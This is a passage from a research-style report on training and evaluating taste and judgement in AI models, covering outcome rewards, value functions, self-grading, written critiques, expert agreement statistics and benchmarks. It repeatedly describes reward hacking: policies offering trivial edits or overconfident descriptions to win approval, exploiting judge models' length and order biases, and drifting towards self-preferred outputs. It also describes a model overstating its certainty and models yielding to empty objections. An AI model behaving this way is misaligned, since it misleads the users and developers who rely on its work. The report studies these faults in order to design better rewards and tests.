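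In one case, the predictor forecast a gain from changing how much text a small model reads before each update. The change usually made the model worse, but no record covered it. In the version without new results, the share of relevant proposals that included the change grew from about 30% to 79%. In the main version, the researchers ran seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor then began to forecast harm from the change, and the share fell to 8%.

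Testing the highest-rated proposals produced an average gain of 17.1 for ordinary models, compared with 10.8 for testing a random selection. An error in the predicted reward does little damage if the policy rarely makes that proposal, so real experiments are most useful where the predicted reward is high.

The measured gain is itself a proxy, because the models in the final tests had fewer than 500 million parameters, and a change that helps them may not help a model a thousand times larger. Testing that would take a much more expensive experiment.

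### Accepted edits and merged code

A company with a popular product sees outcomes every day at almost no cost. It could reward a coding assistant whenever a programmer keeps a suggested edit or maintainers merge its patch. These events seem more objective than a thumbs-up because they show what people decide to do with their own code.

But the programmer decides whether to accept the edit before its consequences appear, so the reward is again a form of approval. A policy could increase its reward by suggesting only trivial edits or by describing its work more confidently. Merging is a stricter test when maintainers review carefully, but it still depends on what they can see at the time of the review.

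Suppose an assistant can offer a quick fix or a careful one. Programmers accept the quick fix 80% of the time, but half of the accepted ones cause trouble within three months. They accept the careful fix only 60% of the time because it takes longer to read, but only 5% of the accepted ones cause trouble in that period. If the model's developer gives a reward of 1 for each accepted fix, the quick fix earns an average of 0.80 and the careful fix 0.60. If the developer waits three months and rewards only accepted fixes that have caused no trouble, the quick fix averages 0.40 and the careful fix 0.57.

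Another way to use hindsight is to ask people for their opinion again once they know the consequences. Si and colleagues did this for research ideas in their second round of reviews. The reviewers could now base their opinions on results, and the AI ideas lost their lead. A developer could likewise ask a user in March whether business advice from January had helped.

Waiting for outcomes has its own problems. An edit that a programmer rejects has no later effects, so the developer can't learn from them whether it was good. A team may rewrite sound code because its needs have changed, and a user may blame good advice for a bad outcome caused by luck. Rewarding code for staying unchanged would also favour code so tangled that programmers are afraid to change it.

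Developers can sometimes test for later consequences early. In the maintainability experiments described earlier, an AI agent built a second change on top of the first, which revealed some faults before a real project needed that second change. This works only when the developer can guess what sort of change will come next.

### Four hundred outcomes

Luck limits all these rewards. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two options and picks the better one 55% of the time, while a coin would pick it 50% of the time. After $n$ independent choices, the standard error of the observed share, its typical chance variation, is about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. For the 5-point advantage to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck,

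$$\frac{2\times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}}=0.05,\qquad n=400$$

The number of outcomes needed falls to 100 for someone who is right 60% of the time and rises to 10,000 for someone who is right 51% of the time. For someone who is right 55% of the time, 400 is optimistic, because their results also vary and would fall short of the threshold about half the time. They would need about 900 outcomes to pass it five times in six.

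These numbers are small for decisions that resolve in a day, but a manager who makes 20 major decisions a year needs 20 years to collect 400 outcomes, plus the time the last ones take to resolve. Carrying out 400 research ideas at 103 hours each would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, and Si and colleagues' ideas were meant to be feasible within three months.

A model can collect outcomes faster than a person because many companies can use it at once. But their results may not be independent. If 400 companies follow its advice, 20 in each of 20 industries, and results within an industry have a correlation of 0.2, their outcomes carry about as much information as 83 independent ones. A recession could also make the same advice look bad in every industry.

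Training can work without proof that each choice was good. If the better option turns out ahead 55% of the time, then in 100 outcomes the reward favours it about 55 times and the worse option about 45 times. Most of these rewards cancel out, but the small remaining push towards the better option adds up over many decisions. Lin and colleagues' predictor was often wrong about individual pairs but still trained a better policy, because it could score thousands of proposals with little compute. A company's choices of which product to build can't be scored in such large numbers.

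When a decision takes five years to resolve, the model that made it will be obsolete before the results arrive. A developer can still use the records to train newer models, much as forecasting researchers use past events, provided the new model doesn't already know how things turned out and conditions haven't changed too much.

The developer can also reward forecasts of events along the way, such as whether a prototype will work by March or a first customer will renew. These events happen sooner than the final result and provide more outcomes per decision, though the outcomes aren't independent. They are also new proxies, because a project can meet every milestone and still not have been worth starting. A reliable estimate of the final result, made partway through, would avoid that problem.

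## The model's own sense of how it is doing

A value function estimates how well the model is doing partway through a task. A chess player who carelessly loses a queen on move 12 knows at once that something went wrong, although the game may last another 28 moves. A model without a value function gets a single bad grade when it loses the game, and training discourages all 40 of its moves equally, including the good ones.

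Research has the same problem. Suppose a model has to find out why a school's exam results fell, and it starts with a 50% chance of success. It decides to study a new textbook, and a thousand steps later it finds that only two classes used the book. Its chance falls to 20%, because it seldom abandons a direction once it has begun. This time it does, looks at a timetable change instead, and finds the reason. A value function can score each step by how much the estimate changed:

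| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the textbook | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finds that only two classes used it | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Switches to the timetable | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| Finds the reason | 0.6 | 1 (the reward) | +0.4 |

If the attempt beat its group's average, GRPO would give all four steps the same positive advantage, so it would encourage choosing the textbook as much as dropping it. The value function gives the switch its own credit. Choosing the textbook scores 0 at first, but after several such projects the value function learns to rate that direction at 0.2 from the start, and choosing it then immediately scores −0.3.

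The check that exposed the problem scores −0.3. If the estimates are accurate, this seemingly unfair penalty doesn't make training discourage checking, because positive and negative scores from checks balance out over many projects.

### Sutskever on emotion and value

Sutskever told Patel that he expects value functions to speed up training because a model could learn from giving up on a direction long before it had a solution to submit. He thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without value functions, so using them would not fix the poor generalisation that worries him more.

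He still thought value functions play a large part in how people learn. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone grading each turn, because they can tell immediately how badly they are driving. The two views are compatible if what matters is how well that sense works in unfamiliar situations. A model's value function is also a learned predictor, so it would probably generalise as poorly as the rest of the model.

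Sutskever suspects that evolution built part of this sense into people as emotion. He recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and seemed fine on tests, but he lost his judgement. He took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives reasons to doubt this reading. The damage may have affected the man's reasoning as well as his emotions, and it's hard to see how someone with no emotion at all could function even that well. One case recalled from memory is also weak evidence about what judgement requires.

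An experiment can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code has a bug. Describing his own research taste, Sutskever said that a belief about how AI ought to work sustains him when results contradict him. He bases that belief on beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. A good value function for research would similarly have to detect when a failed experiment is poor evidence against an idea.

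### Why DeepSeek left out the value function

Patel raised two doubts that he remembered from the paper on DeepSeek's R1 model. The first was that a problem has so many possible paths that a model may struggle to learn what each is worth. The second was that a programmer with a wrong idea often goes back and changes it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, make the second point but not the first when they compare training methods. They argue that long reasoning often revises or contradicts its early steps, so those steps are a poor guide to the final reward. They also object to the computing resources a value model needs, since it is usually about as large as the policy.

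They compared GRPO with an older method, PPO, which uses a value model, on mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse at its usual setting but came close to GRPO after tuning. The setting, $\lambda$, controls how far back credit travels. If $\delta_t$ is the change in the estimate at step $t$, as in the table, the advantage is

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

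At the usual value of 0.95, a discovery has practically no effect on the score of a choice made a thousand tokens earlier. At 1, which worked better, the changes in the estimate add up to the final reward minus the estimate at step $t$. The score then depends mostly on the final reward, and the value model only supplies the estimate to compare it with. PPO therefore caught up by relying less on its step-by-step estimates, which supports the doubt about them, at least for one small model on one kind of task.

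Sutskever replied that the doubt showed a "lack of faith in deep learning". He agreed that such estimates might be hard to learn but expects developers to manage it. A value function can also take revision into account, because it predicts how the model usually fares from a given point, including how often it goes back. But if a model nearly always corrects its mistakes in time, the estimate will barely change when it makes one, so the model will learn little about avoiding them.

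Developers can compare single steps instead of predicting the final result. *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (2025) describes a critic that learns from pairs of possible next actions, one preferred to the other. At each step, the searching model proposes ten actions and takes the one the critic scores highest. The preferences between actions are the outside anchor, a source of correction that doesn't depend on the model's own opinion. This method works only if someone can recognise a good step before seeing its result.

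### The argument from agency

A more ambitious argument is that a model could learn taste mainly through its own evaluator. People acquire literary taste or scientific judgement from patchy and often mistaken feedback. They develop their own sense of quality and apply it to unfinished work. On this argument, an outside reward needn't be right about everything. It only has to correct the model's internal evaluator often enough to anchor it.

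The argument also holds that training shapes only what the model was responsible for. A child who is given a finished plan for a science project learns to carry out plans, but to learn which questions are worth asking, the child has to pick the question, design the experiment and see the outcome. Language models spend the longest phase of their training predicting text they didn't choose, and then mostly solve problems that developers set. If taste includes a sense of what is worth attempting, they would need to choose their own problems, preferably from early in training, before their habits are fixed.

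In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the probability of tokens the model wrote, so a model that never picks a problem gets no reward for picking well. Some evidence suggests that a simple outside reward can produce an internal evaluator. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a model rewarded by fixed rules began to check and revise its own reasoning during training. But the text it had learned from already contained many worked solutions, and there is far more to check in mathematics than in fiction.

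Much of the rest is analogy. In a classic experiment, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein let one kitten walk around a chamber while its movements carried a second kitten in a gondola. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learned to guide its paws by sight. But language models clearly learn a great deal passively, since most of their knowledge comes from predicting other people's text. The copies of GPT-4o that learned to imitate award-winning authors also became better writers without choosing anything.

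The kitten experiment suggests a way to test the argument. One copy of a model would choose its own research problems and learn from how they turned out. A second copy would work on the same problems in the same order and be rewarded for its results, but would not choose the problems. If the argument is right, held-out experts would prefer the first copy's later choices, and the difference would be larger if that copy started choosing earlier in training. If the two copies chose equally well, practice on good problems would be enough, without choosing them. Lin and colleagues' model, which proposed changes to the training of small language models, got better at deciding what to try, but they had no such second copy to compare it with.

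### Models that grade themselves

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to anchor a model's own evaluator for creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers. K2 wrote several answers to each prompt and ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Its judging had three outside anchors: the collections of preferences it first learned from, Moonshot's criteria for good answers, and tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot kept updating K2's judging on the checkable tasks, expecting the improvement to carry over to subjective ones.

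That expectation depends on the kind of generalisation that Sutskever thinks models are bad at. A critic can get better at spotting a false step in a proof without getting better at spotting a dull story. In July 2025, K2 ranked fifth among all models on a public site where users vote on answers without knowing which models wrote them. But the ranking reflects all of K2's training, so it doesn't show how much the self-grading contributed.

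Moonshot warns that K2 may overstate its certainty because the criteria favoured clear, single answers and penalised phrases such as "I might be wrong". Checkable tasks are unlikely to correct this, because a task with one right answer does little to teach a critic to reward justified doubt.

Two later methods tie the model's self-grading more closely to an outside check. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent uses its own judgement only to compare attempts that have already passed the tests. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with those of a newer Moonshot model. Agreement was generally between 0.6 and 0.7, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing between two equally common verdicts gives about 0.5. Agreement slipped late in training but the agent's results kept improving, so even mediocre judgement was useful once the tests had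 removed the worst attempts.

*AudioRSI* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about sound, and adds the two signals together:

$$R=R_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,R_{\text{self}}$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is the anchor, and $R_{\text{self}}$ is the share of comparisons that the attempt's reasoning wins when a copy of the same model judges them. The weight $\alpha$ is 1. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a wrong answer whose reasoning wins every comparison gets the same total as a right answer whose reasoning wins none. With any weight below 1, every right answer would score higher than every wrong one.

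### Learning from written critiques

A written critique can identify what is wrong with an attempt, which a single number can't. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, had an 8-billion-parameter model attempt a task, read a critique from a model about 30 times as large, and try again. The critiques gave the smaller model an outside check on its work. The researchers measured first attempts, made without a critique, because users usually want a good answer the first time.

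Song and colleagues tested two ways of learning from the critiques. The first trains the model to give its revised answer at the first attempt. Suppose a quarter of first attempts succeed and every revision does. GRPO would compare the revisions only with one another, which gives each an advantage of 0, so the model would learn nothing from them. Song and colleagues instead compared them with the average first attempt, which gives each an advantage of +0.75. The second method trains the model to predict the wording of the critique, in addition to ordinary training on both attempts.

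| Test (first attempts only) | GRPO, no critiques | GRPO with critiques | Also predicting critiques | Learning from revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (% right) | 37.3 | 35.2 | 88.0 | 80.2 |
| MATH-500 (% right) | 52.6 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 54.8 |
| LitBench, stories (1–10) | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| WritingBench, varied writing (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.7 |

Reading critiques during ordinary training barely helped on most of these tests, because the model learned to use a critique when it had one, not to do without it. Learning to predict them helped much more. This is some of the best evidence that better judging can lead to better producing, since predicting a critique doesn't involve writing a better answer. (Tong and colleagues' citation judge also improved research ideas, but as the reward for a separate model.)

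The model had trained only on stories, and predicting critiques raised its story score by 2 points but its score for varied writing by only 0.1. Judge models also scored the writing, so part of the gain may come from learning what they score highly.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for its own critiques when they led to better second attempts. In mathematics, this did not make its self-criticism more useful. Also training it to predict the larger model's critiques did help, so in this case the model needed an outside example of good criticism.

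Even a useful reward for critiques can credit a vague comment when the next draft improved for some other reason. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a reward that depends on whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, and whether the new draft improved on that weakness. A judge model decides all three, so its taste limits what the critic can learn.

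### Drifting towards what the model already likes

A model that both writes and judges uses the same parameters for both tasks, so mistakes can spread between them as easily as improvements. Suppose a model slightly overrates ominous endings. It rewards its own stories that have them and writes more of those stories, and the same updates may make it overrate such endings even more. If it grades its stories by comparing them with one another, the average reward doesn't reveal the problem, just as in the tournament of research ideas.

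In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect while training a model to answer safely. They made some of the model's verdicts wrong, then either let it keep judging itself or used a frozen copy as the judge. After the same first update, answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points with self-judging and by 0.1 with the frozen judge. Most of this further drop therefore came from the judge changing along with the model it was judging. But a frozen judge becomes easier to exploit as the model being trained changes, as happened in Goel and colleagues' research-plan experiment.

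Judgements or examples from outside the model can reduce both problems. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found that self-rewarding models give too much credit to mistakes they are confident about, and reduced this by combining verdicts from several different models. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) has the model judge its own answers alongside one good answer from a stronger model. But several models may share the same bad taste, and a single good answer shows only one way to be good. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek relied on examples from human annotators and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps to reduce reward hacking.

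Zhu and colleagues' model improved when its verdicts agreed with an outside judge's about 85% of the time and got worse when they agreed about 72% of the time. The threshold varied with the model and the task, so it may not apply to writing. If it does, a model grading its own writing would probably be too unreliable from the start, since even the reward model that Li and colleagues trained on screenwriters' choices agreed with screenwriters only 68% of the time. The coding agent improved with a judge that was probably no better, but it could also rely on tests. Stories have no such tests, so a model learning to write them would need experts to check its verdicts throughout training.

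## Measuring taste and judgement

After training a model by any of these methods, a developer needs to know whether its taste improved or only its score. A test that could show this would also make an excellent reward, but models trained on it would learn to exploit its errors, making it a less reliable measure of taste. Developers therefore have to keep the test out of training and replace it whenever it leaks in.

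Most tests also take experts' judgements as the right answers, so their precision depends on how far experts agree.

### How far experts agree

Percentages overstate agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Two committees that each reject three quarters of all papers at random will still agree on 62.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

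Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2021 the organisers had two independent committees review each of 882 papers, and the committees reached the same decision on 77.0% of them. On average, the committees accepted 22.7% of the papers. Random decisions at that rate would agree 64.9% of the time, so kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is (0.770 − 0.649)/(1 − 0.649), or about 0.34. This counts 118 withdrawn papers as agreed rejections. Without them, kappa is about 0.31.

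One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed even less about the best papers. One picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Co-authors also disagreed, about a third of the time, when they ranked the papers they had written together.

NeurIPS had run a similar experiment in 2014 with 166 papers, and its results give a kappa of about 0.33. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) corrected the 2014 scores for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient. Half of the remaining variation reflected qualities of the paper that reviewers agreed on, and the other half reflected individual reviewers' opinions. Seven years later, the accepted papers' scores had no detectable correlation with their citations, partly because those scores cover a narrow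 range. Among rejected papers, higher scores were associated with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

In creative writing, agreement depends heavily on who is judging. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study of literary imitation, trained writers agreed with one another much more than general readers did. WritingPreferenceBench, the story-preference test described earlier, excludes pairs its annotators disagreed on, so its scores reflect the clearer cases.

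### What disagreement implies for a model's score

Suppose one of two proposals is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability $q$. Two experts then agree with probability $a=q^2+(1-q)^2$, which gives

$$q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If experts agree 68% of the time, $q$ is 80%, so a model that always picked the better proposal would match an individual expert's choice only 80% of the time. The maximum is lower if some pairs are easy to judge and others are very close. For example, if all experts agree on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they still agree 68% of the time overall, but no model can match an individual expert more than 68% of the time.

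Thus, a model that agrees with experts more often than they agree with one another may not have better taste than they do. It may just make fewer careless mistakes.

This calculation treats all disagreement as error, but some of it reflects different tastes. If half the experts always choose spare prose and half always choose ornate prose, two experts picked at random agree half the time, as if they had tossed coins. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't do better than 50%, but a model with information about each reader's taste could be right every time. To tell different tastes from guessing, a developer can show the experts the same pairs again a few weeks later. If their disagreement came from taste, they will repeat their earlier choices rather than contradict themselves.

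In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score research proposals and then discuss their differences in pairs to find out why they disagreed. In 37% of the disagreements, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, interpreted the task differently or not known about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that an experiment could settle, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which is the closest of these causes to a difference in taste. The remaining 19% had other causes.

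Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time with others who had judged the same proposals. Afterwards, agreement was 49% for all revised preferences but 68% for those held with strong confidence. Discussion seems to have made researchers' confidence a better guide to whether others would agree.

Keeping only confident judgements makes a test more reliable, but it also removes the difficult choices where people most want good taste. Agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on their number of references. They also warn against trying to remove subjectivity from reviewing, because when mistakes are inevitable, varied ones are less likely to shut out the same kind of paper every time.

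### Choosing between two works

The easiest way to test a model's taste is to ask it which of two works is better. *TastyBench*, an early-stage study that Parv Mahajan and two co-authors posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, used 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, ranked by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months. The researchers gave models a summary of each paper's idea without its results and asked which of two projects to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking. When Gemini could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking.

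The researchers concluded that these models did not have superhuman research taste. They couldn't tell whether the models were worse than people, because *TastyBench* has no human baseline. All 38 papers in the test had also been published and had at least 20 citations, so it didn't measure whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail.

Baig and colleagues' test does include a human baseline. The test uses 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for which one researcher had a strong and confident preference. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and most of the other 18 models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* also objected that the researchers had only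 about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable wrote little and couldn't search the web, so both may have judged less well than they could.

A benchmark's answer key can be a poor measure of taste. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks models to predict a "taste" score for 300 papers in six fields. Citations, the journal's prestige, and the size and internationality of the team make up 55% of that score, so a model gets credit for recognising a large international team. Models generally did better when they could search academic databases, but those databases also supplied much of the data behind the scores.

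A test can also reveal its answers by accident. For *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) at the company Chance AI had three experts judge 250 pairs of designs, book covers and similar items. The better item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so always picking the first item would have scored 95.6%. A program that looked only for a telltale word in the file names scored 91.2%. After the researchers randomised the order, all five models they tested still got every pair of books, brands and technical designs right. The experts had also agreed on all of those pairs, so the pairs were too easy to measure taste.

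### Producing work for experts to compare

Choosing between finished works doesn't test whether a model can produce a good one. Experts can test this by comparing a model's work with other work without knowing who produced either. *Ideation Arena* (2026) reports more than 6,000 such comparisons, in which active researchers judged AI-generated research ideas.

The judges may still guess the source. Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers rate 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026. The reviewers thought 86% of the proposals were AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers. Low ratings may therefore partly reflect a dislike of AI writing. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the proposals trailed the papers by 20 points out of 100 on expected success but by only 4 on presentation. The comparison also favoured the papers, because their authors had presumably dropped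 ideas that failed.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to measure taste without reviewers. They gave six models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models' proposals matched the ideas in those papers about 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The proposals often shared a paper's problem and motivation but rarely its approach. For example, one paper and one proposal were both about reducing the time a model spends loading its components. The paper's method was to retrain the part that selects components to reuse recent ones, while the proposal was to leave the model unchanged and try to predict which components it would need.

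However, counting how many of a model's ideas match those of human researchers is a poor substitute for expert review. Of the six models, Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 Meta model, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

### Decisions with known results

Tests based on results don't rely on anyone's opinion. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points at which AI agents working on software or machine-learning tasks could have taken either of two directions. Some came from two attempts at the same task that diverged and had different outcomes. Others came from single attempts in which the agent took a wrong direction and later corrected itself. The model being tested sees the work up to that point and chooses a direction.

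As in Tong and colleagues' tests, an answer must be right in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. When the work so far contained a decisive clue, the models averaged 62.3%. When only substantial further work could show which direction was better, they averaged 21.0%, which is no better than guessing, and giving two of the models more time to reason didn't help. These last cases come close to testing judgement as defined earlier.

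Two human reviewers who saw the outcomes agreed with 98.8% of the labels where they had a clear preference. That supports the labels, but it doesn't show that anyone could have chosen correctly in advance. Some of the hardest questions may have been impossible for a person or model to answer at the time.

Pan and colleagues also used such decisions for training. A teacher model with access to the better direction explained the choice, and a student model learned from the explanations. The student then chose better on new tasks and completed more software tasks. This is good evidence that hindsight can teach judgement, but a developer who trains on these decisions can't also use them as a test.

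*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests a longer series of decisions. A model receives one of eight machine-learning problems and decides which experiments to run. A second model writes the code, so programming skill matters less. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a result and the model reached it in 20, the model scores 2.

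Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. It therefore beat even the best expert attempts, whereas models did much worse than researchers in Baig and colleagues' test. The most likely reason for the difference is that models get quick, clear scores on the *TasteVal* problems and can correct bad guesses, but get no such feedback when judging a proposal.

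Two older models scored lower without that feedback. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four problems are too few to rule out chance. The experts, unlike the models in this test, knew how their work would be scored.

The transcripts also showed a weakness in Claude Fable 5.1's judgement. It rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. *TasteVal* doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, because the researchers choose the problems.

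### Agents that design tests

Designing a good test also takes taste, since someone has to decide what is worth measuring. In the Meta-led project that also learned rubrics from experts' text, Li and colleagues studied this with a system called AutoBenchmark. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, designed tests with ten research tasks each and revised them over ten rounds. In each round, it and a weaker model attempted the tasks. Muse Spark also checked whether each test was valid and solvable, since an impossible test would be useless.

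Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the design, then took the best version of each test. A lower score means a harder test.

| Test | Human direction | Opus 5 score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Topic chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench | Detailed instructions and source material | 65.9 |
| Graveyard Bench | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Graveyard Bench | Detailed instructions and source material | 84.4 |

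Rebuttal Bench has models judge whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' criticisms. Graveyard Bench has them propose research ideas and penalises ideas that past studies have shown to be dead ends.

The fall from 98.0 to 65.9 overstates the effect of human direction, because the agent chose a different topic when it worked alone. On the same topic, detailed direction lowered the score by 17.2 points for Rebuttal Bench and 6.3 for Graveyard Bench. There are only ten tasks, so 6.3 points is less than one task is worth. Only one run had no human direction.

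A third test, with tasks involving hard-to-notice faults that make a trained model worse, gives a better comparison. After five rounds, Muse Spark was still scoring above 92 on its own test. The researchers then continued the run both with and without three pieces of human advice, such as using complete files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2 with the advice and to 88.1 without it.

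These results suggest that people still help by saying specifically what to measure and how. But difficulty is only a proxy for a test's quality, and the same model designed, attempted and reviewed the tests. The model's reviews caught real faults, including answers left in the files and a source that the agent had cited but never retrieved. No independent experts judged whether the finished tests were worth taking.

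### Faults in judge models

Experts are expensive, so many of the results in earlier sections rely on judge models, which have several known faults. For example, in Baig and colleagues' test, reversing the order of two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Asking in both orders exposes this inconsistency but doesn't improve the model's judgement.

A judge's preference for longer text can make a model seem to write better when it doesn't. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good stories 60% of the time. If training only makes a model's stories longer, the trained model will win 60% of its comparisons with the untrained one.

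Judges can also apply the wrong criterion. When two proposals in Baig and colleagues' test answered the same prompt, models often chose the one that answered it more directly, even though they were instructed not to. Hiding the prompt improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one.

A judge may also favour work by models from its own family. This could have happened when Tong and colleagues had three leading models vote on research ideas, including ideas those models had produced. Zhong and colleagues avoided this by using a judge from OpenAI, since they weren't testing any OpenAI models.

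But a judge from another company may still have tastes common to AI models. Gu and colleagues trained reward models on individual researchers' ratings of ideas, and another on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5. When Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had rated two ideas differently, the reward model trained on Haiku's ratings put them in the same order as Gemini 91% of the time. It matched one of the two human researchers only 46% of the time, though the people and the models rated ideas in different formats. Still, Gemini's agreement with Haiku would be weak evidence that a person would agree too.

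For the same reason, using a panel of judges may improve accuracy less than it seems to. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes do the most harm when the judge used in training also makes them, because the policy has learned to exploit them.

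Feasibility may be one of these shared blind spots. *Ideation Arena* found that 14 models disagreed with human experts most about whether an idea was feasible. A test that relied on judge models could therefore have missed the loss of feasibility that Goel and colleagues' experts noticed in research plans after training.

### Testing a claimed gain in taste

The main test of whether a new reward has taught a model to write better research proposals should be a comparison of its proposals from before and after training, judged by experts who had no part in the reward. Since a model wrote both proposals, a general dislike of AI writing would affect them equally. The experts should work without the training rubric, because Mahmoud and colleagues' judges reversed their verdict when they stopped using theirs. The experts should also judge some pairs twice, to show how consistent they are. A third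 version of the model, trained for as long with an ordinary reward, would show whether the new reward caused the gain.

The proposals should be about the same length. The developer can set a word limit for both models and compare only pairs that are within, say, 10% of each other in length. Cutting the longer proposal afterwards would be unfair because it could remove the conclusion.

The test should then move to fields and kinds of work that the training didn't cover. A model trained on machine-learning proposals could write biology proposals or review other people's. If it improves only on machine-learning proposals, it may have learned a useful format without gaining much taste.

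To test recognition, the developer can have the model judge work that appeared after its training data ended, so memory of which papers became famous can't help it. Zhong and colleagues found no sign that such memory helped in their test. The two models trained before 2026 matched that year's ideas at 26% of the human level, compared with 14% for the four newer models. But the older and newer models were different models, so the comparison doesn't rule out an advantage from memory.

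A model with taste should also keep a sound opinion when someone objects without a good reason. To test this, the developer can have the model choose between pairs on which experts strongly agree, then disagree with its choice. Some objections should be empty, such as "I'm an expert and I think you're wrong", and others should point out a real fault that the experts had found. The test needs both kinds because using only empty objections would reward a model for never changing its mind. A model that abandoned 40% of its correct choices after an empty objection and corrected 45% of its wrong ones after a sound one would mostly be responding to pressure. If those rates were 5% and 70%, it would be responding to reasons.

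Finally, the developer should repeat the expert comparison at several points during training, because the reward can keep rising after the model's work has stopped improving. But if the developer uses the experts' verdicts to pick the best version, luck tends to inflate that version's score. If ten versions are all exactly as good as the original and each is compared with it 100 times, the luckiest will win about 58% of its comparisons on average. The developer therefore needs new experts to judge the chosen version on new tasks.
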